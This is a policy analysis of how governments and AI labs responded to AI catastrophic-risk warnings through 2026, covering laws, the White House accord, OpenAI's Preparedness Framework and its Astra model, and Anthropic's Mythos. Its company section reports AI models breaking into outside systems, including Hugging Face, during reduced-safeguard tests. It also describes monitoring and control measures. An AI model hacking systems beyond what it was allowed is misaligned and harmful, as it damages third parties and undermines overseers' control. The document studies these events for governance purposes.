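In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and hundreds of researchers signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Governments responded within months. In July seven companies promised the Biden administration, among other things, to have outsiders test their models' security before release. In October Biden ordered developers to report safety-test results for any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold no known model had yet reached. A few days later 28 countries, including the United States and China, declared at Bletchley Park in England that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

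Of these responses, only Biden's order required companies to do anything, and Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. The next month, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

Some American politicians continued to say that AI could be catastrophic. *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, collects statements that members of both parties made in the summer of 2025. One politician called superintelligence "one of the largest existential threats that we face right now". Another, opposing a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, refused to vote for "the development of skynet". The Senate rejected the ban by 99 votes to 1. Because the page is part of a campaign against superintelligence and its quotations are selected,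 it doesn't show how common these views are among politicians. Trump had told the podcaster Logan Paul in June 2024 that some people thought AI "takes over the human race".

### The insiders' warnings of 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. This is a smaller request than asking governments to slow AI down immediately.

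Amodei went further on 12 September by calling on AI companies to slow down. Altman, Musk and Hassabis backed him. In November, he outlined a law for frontier labs in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would make risk assessments and outside testing mandatory, put evaluators inside the labs and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

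These are strategic warnings, since none specifies when or how a disaster would happen. But Amodei's November plan includes specific precautions, so an official who accepted the warning would not have to work out a response from scratch.

There is some reason to think he meant it. RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026), an AFP report, says that growing alarm about AI was sending stocks down that week, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. A chief executive who cared only about the share price would have avoided alarming investors at that time. Anthropic's share prospectus also warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but this is much weaker evidence, because companies list every risk they can think of to protect themselves from lawsuits.

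### The White House from September to December 2026

Trump replied to the warnings on 14 September with six social media posts. He called the fear that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", said the United States could not afford to lose an AI race with China, and accused Amodei of pretending to be a "perfect little angel". *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026) reports that he presented himself as a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI and described efforts to limit the technology as a "SICK conspiracy". *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) points out that Trump was putting AI risk in the same category as climate change and the investigation into his links with Russia.

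Fifteen days later, on 29 September, Trump met the heads of the largest AI companies at the White House. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a one-page and deliberately light-touch pact. The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give staff enough authority to stop models from hacking other systems, bring in outside evaluators, and have a board committee review progress. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism.

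AI companies promised outside testing in July 2023. Three years later, after AI models had broken into real companies' systems, the government obtained a promise with similar terms. The new accord does mention future "laws or regulations", and both Amodei and Zuckerberg called it a start. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), Trump also used the occasion to support building data centres quickly and planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

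On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force". *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would head it. The next day *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (The News International, 2026) reported that Trump had not said what powers it would have. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to answer questions about how the government should handle AI. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) also reported that the task force had commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three kinds of risk: cyberattacks and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and the control of models.

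Trump's tone softened a little in November. Reuters quoted him early that month as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". The remarks are consistent if he meant guardrails that companies adopt voluntarily.

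On 3 December the White House announced dates for carrying out the accord, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 December each company is to form a safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the auditing deadline by signing a contract with an auditor on 31 December.

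All of this is voluntary. The firmest federal action of the year was the June order that suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models.

### Congress and the states

*The strongest AI bills yet*, published in the newsletter Transformer in December 2026, compared three major proposals in Congress. Each would create an AI regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties in ways nobody intended. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, but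 most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

None of the three is law. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, with one Republican backer. Duball reports that in September Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said technical progress had made the recommendations of an earlier House task force obsolete and that consensus was "elusive". But his argument would apply to next year's proposals too. And while progress can make a detailed technical rule obsolete, it doesn't make a duty to report accidents obsolete.

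States have done more. Most of their AI laws deal with narrower matters such as chatbots, but three states have passed laws on frontier models. The table compares these laws with the European Union's AI Act. The dates and duties for New York and Illinois come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Law | Takes effect | Main duties for frontier developers |
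|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | August 2025 for general-purpose models | Assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine companies and restrict or withdraw a model. |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report incidents within 15 days. |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. |
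| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar to the other states, plus annual independent audits from 2028. |

The state laws mostly require documents and reports. In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stronger bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. He signed SB 53 a year later. Trump has also tried to weaken the states' role, and in December 2025 he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

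### The European Union, Britain and China

The EU has the strongest law of the four, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, by more than a year. Businesses had complained about the burden, and the technical standards were late. The proposal did not change the starting date for the duties on frontier models.

Britain set up the world's first government institute for AI safety research in 2023 but has been slow to legislate. The Labour Party won the 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the few companies building the most powerful models, but by the end of 2025 its government had not introduced a bill. It had also renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, to emphasise crime and national security.

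Britain's main planning document, the National Security Risk Assessment, may also exclude AI dangers that the government pays an institute to study. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) explains that the assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, as well as any with an estimated likelihood below one in 100,000 years. The assessment treats AI as something that makes other risks worse over time rather than as a possible cause of a sudden crisis.

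Researchers suggest that governments start with the response they would need and work backwards to plan for it. For example, officials could ask who would notice if a model copied itself onto rented computers tomorrow, which agency would be in charge, and what legal power it would have to shut the computers down. They can answer these questions without agreeing on how likely the event is. In a small trial, the researchers judged that most of the powers they examined would not be usable in time without preparation. They rated only 13 of 65 powers, each at most twice, so the method matters more than the result.

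China has regulated public chatbots since August 2023, when it began requiring security assessments for services that could influence public opinion. In 2025 it dropped plans for a general AI law from its legislative agenda. On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei's call, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that AI endangered China's national security. RTL Today reports that he singled out American models with advanced hacking abilities and called AI "the main battleground for global technological competition". Chen took the capabilities of American AI seriously, but he described the danger as a foreign threat, which a country can respond to by building its own AI faster.

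### What governments have spent

Public money has gone mainly to building AI. Britain put £100 million into the taskforce that became its safety institute, then in 2025 promised £750 million for one supercomputer in Edinburgh. Congress provided up to $10 million in 2024 to set up an American safety institute. In February 2025 the EU announced a plan to raise €200 billion of public and private investment in AI, including €20 billion for very large data centres.

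These figures are not directly comparable, because some are promises, the European total is mostly private money, and a testing team will always cost less than a supercomputer. They still show that governments have so far mostly bought inexpensive precautions.

### Public opinion

The American public is more worried about AI than its government is. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said it was developing too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll cited by Our World in Data, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. An Ipsos survey of 32 countries found that people in Europe and North America were more nervous about AI, while people in Asia and Latin America were more excited.

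Surveys of officials are rarer. The survey of American local officials compared responses from 2022 and 2023, so it does not measure how they or national leaders reacted to the warnings of 2026.

People can tell a pollster they are concerned about extinction without giving anything up. The AI-related questions that Americans voted on on 3 November were mostly about data centres. CNBC counted 41 local measures in ten states, and voters sided against data centres in nearly all of them. Opponents talked about electricity bills, water and air pollution. A politician reading these results would learn that data centres lose votes, but not whether voters would accept slower medical research or a smaller lead over China to reduce the risk of extinction.

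### The charge of regulatory capture

Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, criticized Amodei's November plan as regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, often by keeping competitors out. The charge is worth taking seriously because a company as large as Anthropic can afford auditors and resident evaluators much more easily than a new company can. Anthropic had also just released the model that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked first, so a rule that slowed every company equally would keep Anthropic ahead.

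Amodei's plan is aimed at frontier labs, so most small companies would not have to follow it. New York's law similarly applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

A better answer is that the waiting period could hurt Anthropic badly. If Chinese companies did not wait, a delay of 60 to 90 days could use up most of the three-month lead that Raschka calculated. A company that wanted only protection from competitors would be foolish to ask for that. Sacks could reply that Amodei expects Congress to drop the delay and keep the paperwork, which is possible. But that would be a reason to keep the delay in the bill rather than reject the whole plan.

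Trump's objection in September was nearly the opposite. He asked why AI companies wanted regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". The same rules could ruin some companies and protect others, but they can't easily do both to Anthropic. If people distrust a warning both when it would help the speaker and when it would hurt them, no chief executive can give a credible one.

### Two warnings graded

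Ikani's three-part grading scheme helps show where these warnings met with difficulty. The grades below roughly apply her definitions to one warning from 2023 and one from 2026.

| Warning | Analysis | Communication | Political reception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement of May 2023, as the Biden administration received it | Moderate success/failure | Full success | Near success |
| Amodei's call of September 2026, as the Trump administration received it | Moderate success/failure | Full success | Significant failure in September, moderate success/failure by December |

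The grades for analysis are provisional because nobody knows yet whether the two warnings are accurate. Both warnings are incomplete, since they give no date or mechanism, and Ikani gives incomplete warnings the middle grade. Communication was easy in both cases. The 2023 signatories included people the White House was already meeting, and Trump answered Amodei within two days.

The difference lay in how political leaders received the warnings. Ikani counts a warning as well received even if leaders dismiss it, as long as they do so on its substance. Trump gave one substantive reason for dismissing the warning, the race with China, but otherwise mostly attacked the motives of the people who gave it. By December his administration had obtained some commitments from the companies, which fits her middle grade, where political bias narrows the options but some action follows. Biden's officials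 understood the warning and used the legal powers they had, though their order did not survive the next election.

### How the first six predictions have fared

The prediction was that governments would respond more to products and spending than to statements. The laws are consistent with this. The EU's and California's rules identify frontier models partly by the computing power used to train them, and New York's law uses revenue. None of these laws covers a company merely for announcing that it intends to build superintelligence. But legislators need something they can measure, so they might have written the same laws even if they believed every announcement. The timing is some evidence against the prediction, because the first voluntary commitments came two months after the extinction statement. But that statement followed ChatGPT's release, and Amodei's call followed the July attack on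 Hugging Face, so neither shows what effect a statement has without a product or incident before it.

The White House's tone fits the prediction that reactions would depend on opinions of the speaker. Trump's attack on Amodei was personal, and Sacks had already blamed alarm about AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials, as Basu reports. Yet Altman and Musk supported Amodei's call, and Musk had spent more than $250 million to help elect Trump in 2024. If reactions depended only on the speaker, Musk's support should have had some effect, although he and Trump had quarrelled since the election. Public opinion fits the prediction less well, because majorities of both parties thought AI was moving too fast.

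Officials were also predicted to accept the general danger but wait for a specific warning before doing anything burdensome. In September, Trump did not accept even the general danger. Other officials behaved more as predicted. The Bletchley declaration acknowledged a possible catastrophe but required nothing. In December the White House repeated an assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". That may well be right, but a government that waits until the threat is immediate will have little time to replace its encryption. The main evidence against the prediction is that the EU and three American states passed laws without waiting for a warning that gave a date. The state laws are light enough to fit the prediction, but it doesn't account for the European Commission's power to withdraw a model.

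Vivid incidents and personal contact have had more visible effects than test scores. METR found that the length of software tasks that AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months, but Duball credits the Hugging Face hack with setting off the latest push for safety. The accord came out of a meeting with chief executives, and CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) notes that the task force followed within a week. But the hack had been public for weeks when Trump called the danger a hoax, so it did not persuade him the way the invasion of Afghanistan persuaded Carter. The midterm elections may also explain his milder tone. He was meeting executives while his party faced worried voters, and the public record is not enough to separate the two influences.

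There is plenty of evidence that critics used suspect motives and failed forecasts against the people giving warnings. Trump answered fears about AI on 21 September by bringing up "the same people that said, 'We'll all be dead'", according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings* (2026). Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop". Yet nobody had to trust Amodei to learn that AI models had broken into outside systems, because OpenAI had reported it and the government could investigate. It is less clear that failed forecasts caused the disbelief. Basu describes Trump as an accelerationist from the start, so he may have already wanted to reject the warnings and used the old forecasts as a reason. The public had heard the same forecasts and was still worried.

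The sequence in which governments acted fits the last of the six predictions best. They began with declarations, institutes and voluntary promises, and Newsom rejected a demanding bill before signing a lighter one. But this prediction was likely to come true in any case, and there are exceptions. In 2024, early in the sequence, the EU gave itself the power to withdraw models. The American order of June 2026 was harsh and came before the mild accord, though it kept a capability from foreigners and did not limit what American companies could build, so it is consistent with a policy of winning the race.

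### Whether governments believed the warnings and raced anyway

These predictions come mostly from cases in which governments misjudged a threat. But a government might believe the warnings about AI and still decide that losing to China, or giving up economic growth, would be worse.

The stated aims of American policy support this. Trump created the task force to "ensure that America continues to lead the World", according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026), and he attached a condition about China to his November remark about guardrails. Even Amodei said after the September meeting that the country had to "win safely". The administration chose internal monitoring, audits and keeping its best models away from foreigners. A government that believed in the danger and wanted to keep racing would probably choose precautions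 like these, because they hardly slow its own companies.

Trump's use of the word "hoax" is harder to explain this way, because he could have defended the race without denying the danger, as Vance and Amodei did in different ways. A leader who believed the warnings might deny them in public to avoid frightening investors, just as Zelensky's public calm in 2022 was poor evidence of what he believed. Trump's posts are still some evidence that he disbelieved the warnings, though his own 2024 remark is some evidence against that.

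The employees' letter suggests a better test of whether officials believe the warnings. If competition with China is the only obstacle, a government that believes them should want tools that would let both countries slow down and check on each other. The United States could develop such tools without slowing down first, but neither the accord nor the December deadlines include any. A serious American effort to build them would be good evidence that officials believe the warnings but feel unable to slow down because of the race. If China offered to take part and Washington still showed no interest, it would be more likely that officials don't believe the warnings or that they want to win.

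Congress's inaction may have a different cause. Many members say they believe the danger is real and have drafted bills to address it, but they lack a majority for any one bill and a president who would sign it.

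## How AI companies have responded to their own warning indicators

A company that publishes a safety framework decides, before it has a launch date to protect, what it will do if a model becomes dangerous. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development as a feature these frameworks share. In 2026, some of these conditions came close to being met for the first time.

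### From a test result to a duty

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical." OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches "High." For a model that reaches "Critical," it must also have these safeguards during development.

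OpenAI classes a model as Critical in hacking if, without human help, it can develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many well-protected systems that people depend on. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. A model also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

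OpenAI starts with automated tests, and decides beforehand what score on each would indicate that a model may have reached a threshold. Staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, which can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask human experts to investigate further. The group considers all the evidence, so no score triggers anything automatically. It then makes a recommendation to the chief executive or someone he designates, who makes the final decision and can do so without the group. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

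The chief executive or his designate also appoints the group's members to one-year terms. The people who judge whether a model is dangerous therefore owe their positions to the person who would have to accept the delay.

If a result is uncertain, staff should treat the test score as a lower bound, because users may later find ways to make the model perform better. They should also start work on safeguards as soon as a model seems likely to cross a threshold. But the framework doesn't say whether development must stop while the group is still unsure.

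The duty to halt has other weaknesses. The 2025 version describes safeguards for High models but not for Critical ones, and OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level. OpenAI may also lower its requirements if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that it says so publicly, stays more protective than the rival and doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. The duty is also voluntary. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which deals with legal requirements, describes the older framework as the company's own approach, which may go further than the law.

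### OpenAI's Astra model

OpenAI had ample warning that its models were getting better at hacking. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that the models' score on one hacking exercise rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. By December, OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach the "High" level of cybersecurity risk, and in February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High.

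On the night of 6 August 2026, after a few days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could no longer rule out Critical capability in Astra, an unreleased model. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The table shows what it did before and after. It paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task.

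| 2026 | What had happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| July | Its models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test | Paused runs in which models could execute code or reach the internet, and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks |
| 7 August | It could not rule out that Astra was Critical | Paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules, and monitored every use of Astra with tools |
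| 18 August | No final judgement yet | Kept its largest planned training run on hold, and said it would revise its framework |
| 28 August | New safety and security requirements were in place | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | It judged that Astra was Critical | Said it would release Astra soon, with limited access to the most advanced hacking abilities |

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), some training and testing of Astra met the stricter rules and continued, while a significant number of other workloads remained paused.

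This may not have broken the framework, because the duty to halt applies when a model reaches Critical, and on 7 August OpenAI had said only that the model might have reached that level. OpenAI made the final judgement on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), and announced at the same time that its safeguards were good enough for release. It therefore never said that it had a Critical model and lacked adequate safeguards, and a company that chooses when to make the judgement can always avoid saying so.

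A more innocent explanation for the 25-day gap is that OpenAI used the time to gather better evidence. Experts had Astra work on a hardened web browser and operating system, and it found unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. But outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI was investigating carefully or delaying because it was convenient, and the framework sets no deadline for the judgement.

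Even so, OpenAI wrote that securing its research environments had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use. In Quek's terms, this is an installment cost, which OpenAI will incur for as long as it keeps the monitors on. The estimate is OpenAI's own, and outsiders might want to check it given the company's earlier promise to give 20% of its computing power to a safety team.

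One of the new monitoring rules handles uncertainty better than the framework does. If the system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. If the framework had required OpenAI to stop unless it could rule out Critical capability, all work on Astra would have stopped on 7 August.

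The evidence for the safeguards is encouraging but incomplete. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests that tried to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Because some requests still got past the model's refusals, OpenAI also relies on separate monitoring. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems 56% of the time when it ran without its normal safeguards, and Astra never did. The framework requires that the risk be "sufficiently" reduced, and OpenAI itself judged whether its product met that requirement.

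### The report about the Preparedness team

On 17 August, ten days after the Astra announcement, the technology site The Next Web relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. An OpenAI spokesperson denied the report, saying "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" and that the research leaders for hacking, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

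Neither of the two accounts disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate risks. CTech reports that OpenAI described the change as integrating safety more deeply into development. This is plausible, because people who work alongside developers may hear about a problem sooner.

The disadvantage, as Constantin points out, is that no single team now has the whole picture. Scattered responsibility contributed to the failures of 1941 and 2001, and it could matter here because the risks are connected. OpenAI warns in its framework that a model good enough at hacking could bypass the tools the company uses to track every other risk.

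OpenAI had also lost its head of safety systems, its former head of mission alignment, its head of ethics and a former leader of its safety teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). People leave for many reasons, and the Astra result still reached the public within a day, about a week after the reported reorganisation. The framework gives the formal role to the Safety Advisory Group in any case. The departures would matter mainly in harder cases, when someone has to notice a danger that no test covers.

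### Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the general public because of a leap in its hacking ability. It instead gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

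Anthropic gave up two months of general sales by restricting its best model, which a company interested only in revenue would be unlikely to do. The restriction was partly good advertising, because it made the model sound extraordinarily powerful, but Epoch AI's review makes it unlikely that it was only advertising.

On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic has kept this arrangement, and in November it released one underlying model under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Claude Mythos 5.2.

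The delay was meant to give defenders a head start, but it is unclear how much they gained. Infosecurity Magazine reported in November that Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI listed 217 as fixed, while another 4,866 had been sent to the software's maintainers. Some maintainers may have fixed flaws without telling Anthropic. Still, two months is a short head start if volunteers have to repair thousands of flaws.

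This case is weaker evidence about if-then commitments than Astra. Anthropic cited the model's hacking ability to justify the restriction, and its managers might have made the same decision without a rule agreed in advance.

### Disclosures about models in outside systems

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google acknowledged that their models had entered real outside systems during tests. Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* judged that the company's models had behaved recklessly but found no attempt at concealment. CNN and The Indian Express reported the confirmations from Meta and Google.

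OpenAI changed its practices most visibly, or at least described its changes in the most detail. It isolated risky research work from the internet and extended its monitoring, which had previously left out some training and testing with tools. Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* on 16 September that the company was introducing a new process for reporting safety problems internally. OpenAI had already promised in the framework that any employee could raise concerns about violations. The new process suggests that the old one missed some problems, though OpenAI may just have had more incidents to handle.

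On 28 September OpenAI went further, writing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI called that an aspiration and was still working on a framework for it. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's controls from training to release, including how it responds to and discloses incidents.

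The Hugging Face incident showed that the tests meant to warn of dangerous capabilities can be among the most dangerous things a company does with a model. Under the framework, staff test a version of the model that almost never refuses, because otherwise they would underestimate what an attacker could do with it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models that broke into Hugging Face were running with reduced safeguards for this purpose. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the attack. The framework's rules about release did not help because they did not yet apply during testing.

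The disclosures are evidence that bad news can reach these companies' leaders and then the public. But the incidents had outside victims, who might have gone public themselves, and California law now requires companies to report serious incidents. A near miss that stayed inside a company's own network would be a better test of its candour.

### Signs that AI is speeding up AI research

Hacking ability is fairly easy to test, but it is harder to measure whether AI is speeding up its own development. Many researchers worry more about this speedup because it could leave less time to deal with every other danger.

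In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published on 20 November 2026, METR estimated that the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. On METR's mostly software tasks, time horizons were about an hour in March 2025 and are doubling about every 3.6 months. If the trend holds, models will reach about 160 hours, a working month, by late summer 2027.

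A long time horizon doesn't prove that research is speeding up, because METR's newest tasks have answers a computer can check, and much research doesn't. Even when models complete a task, researchers may still have to wait for computing power or experimental results.

Two days later OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly its base models predict text they haven't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, although standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. This record measures progress more directly, but it covers only one company and one kind of text, and it doesn't show how much of the acceleration came from AI rather than from people or extra computing power.

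Google DeepMind has given two accounts of whether AI is speeding up its own progress. In October, according to Decrypt, it reported no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The lab credited the unusually good results of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International.

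Both statements could be true. AI might contribute a lot to each new model without making models arrive faster if each improvement is harder to find than the last. The situation might also have changed in the weeks between the two statements. The October statement deserves more weight because it came with measurements, while the other came from an executive with a new model to promote, who had a reason to make its development sound remarkable. Together, the statements would be of little use to officials watching for an acceleration, since the company never said what result would make it change course.

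OpenAI did agree on a level that would require action. Under its framework, a model is Critical for self-improvement if it is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. OpenAI must then halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A model reaches the lower High threshold if its effect is equivalent to giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. This requires only tighter security. The research intern that OpenAI announced in September sounds close to the High threshold.

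METR's sevenfold figure isn't comparable to OpenAI's fivefold threshold, because OpenAI's framework counts generations of models and a drop in loss doesn't show how many generations have passed. The framework includes neither time horizons nor pretraining loss, so no value of either would oblige the company to do anything.

The fivefold threshold would also be met very late. OpenAI's example is a generation that takes four weeks, which implies that one took about 20 weeks in 2024. If "several months" means four, OpenAI could build four generations of models before meeting the condition, progress that would have taken about a year and a half at the 2024 pace. Like a famine declaration, this indicator mostly confirms that what people feared has already happened. The other condition, a superhuman research agent, could be met sooner, but the framework doesn't specify a test for one.

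### Proposals for better warning systems

Mengesha and colleagues note that published thresholds differ substantially between companies and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm that a model has crossed one. They want governments to harmonise the thresholds, verify the results and enforce the promised responses.

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that the frameworks give a company fairly good guidance on when to tighten its own safeguards, but are built on the assumption that prevention will work. They don't set out how companies, cloud providers and governments should respond together when it fails. They also cover each danger separately, although a hacking incident could, for example, disable a biological laboratory's safety controls. He attributes the gap to incentives, because a company that prepares for such events bears the full cost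 and shares the benefit with everyone.

His remedy is a public registry of if-then plans. An independent panel would write scenarios, and each company or agency would file what it would do in each one, at what threshold and with what resources. The authority running the registry could then find gaps and conflicts before a crisis. Companies might also post bonds that they would forfeit if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. This would move their promises from cheap talk to something much closer to a binding commitment. But someone would have to decide whether the trigger had been met, and the Astra case shows how much depends on that decision.

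*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) borrows from the banking rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Its premise is that discovering a risk is not the same as acting on it. Mehta proposes that companies and outside testers report dangerous findings to a government clearinghouse, which would pass them to specialist groups with prepared response plans. The proposal covers models that companies use internally, which most regulation misses.

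Mehta would also require stronger controls as the possible damage grows. He estimates this damage by multiplying a model's training compute by its autonomy and its reach, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A model with a compute score of 100, an autonomy of 0.9 and a reach of only 0.01, because it is in a sealed test environment, would score 0.9. If it got out and its reach rose to 0.5, it would score 45. Mehta sets a minimum reach for powerful models so that nobody treats a sealed model as harmless, which seems wise after the Hugging Face incident.

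A second measure counts the hours testers have spent trying to make a model misbehave, and gives more weight to independent testers and to those with better access. Under Mehta's provisional weights, 1,000 hours of testing by outsiders count as 200 if they can only send the model questions, and as 1,000 if they have full access to its internals. This would discourage companies from advertising a large amount of superficial testing.

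Nobody has tried either scheme. Mehta acknowledges that neither of the American agencies he proposes for the job can compel reports. Both schemes would get information to governments faster, which helps little if officials have already decided not to slow development.

### How the seventh prediction has fared

The last prediction was that warnings would not reach an organisation's leaders, or that managers would reinterpret a threshold once they reached it.

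The public record gives little support to the first part. OpenAI's leaders acted on the Astra tests within days, and several companies published embarrassing incidents. But outsiders mostly see the warnings that reached a company's leaders. Siman-Tov's reports became famous only because a war followed, and if a manager at an AI company shelved a similar report today, outsiders probably wouldn't know.

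The evidence for the second part is stronger, though mixed. OpenAI began rewriting its rules just as a model reached their threshold. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) points out that most of the framework dates back to 2023. OpenAI had said in 2025 that it would update the framework before any model became Critical, so it was late in doing something it had promised. The changes it described in August were also mostly stricter than the old rules, adding monitoring and requiring stronger evidence of good behaviour during training. However, OpenAI treated a published rule that said "halt" as though it allowed the company to continue the parts that were secure enough, even if that may be a better rule.

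Some thresholds worked as intended. OpenAI outlined stronger safeguards in June 2025, when its models were approaching the High threshold in biology, and it prepared for High hacking ability before any model had reached it. In both cases it acted before the tests were conclusive, which Israeli officers failed to do in 2023. These thresholds allowed OpenAI to sell a model once it had added the required safeguards. The Critical threshold required much more, and OpenAI followed it only in part.

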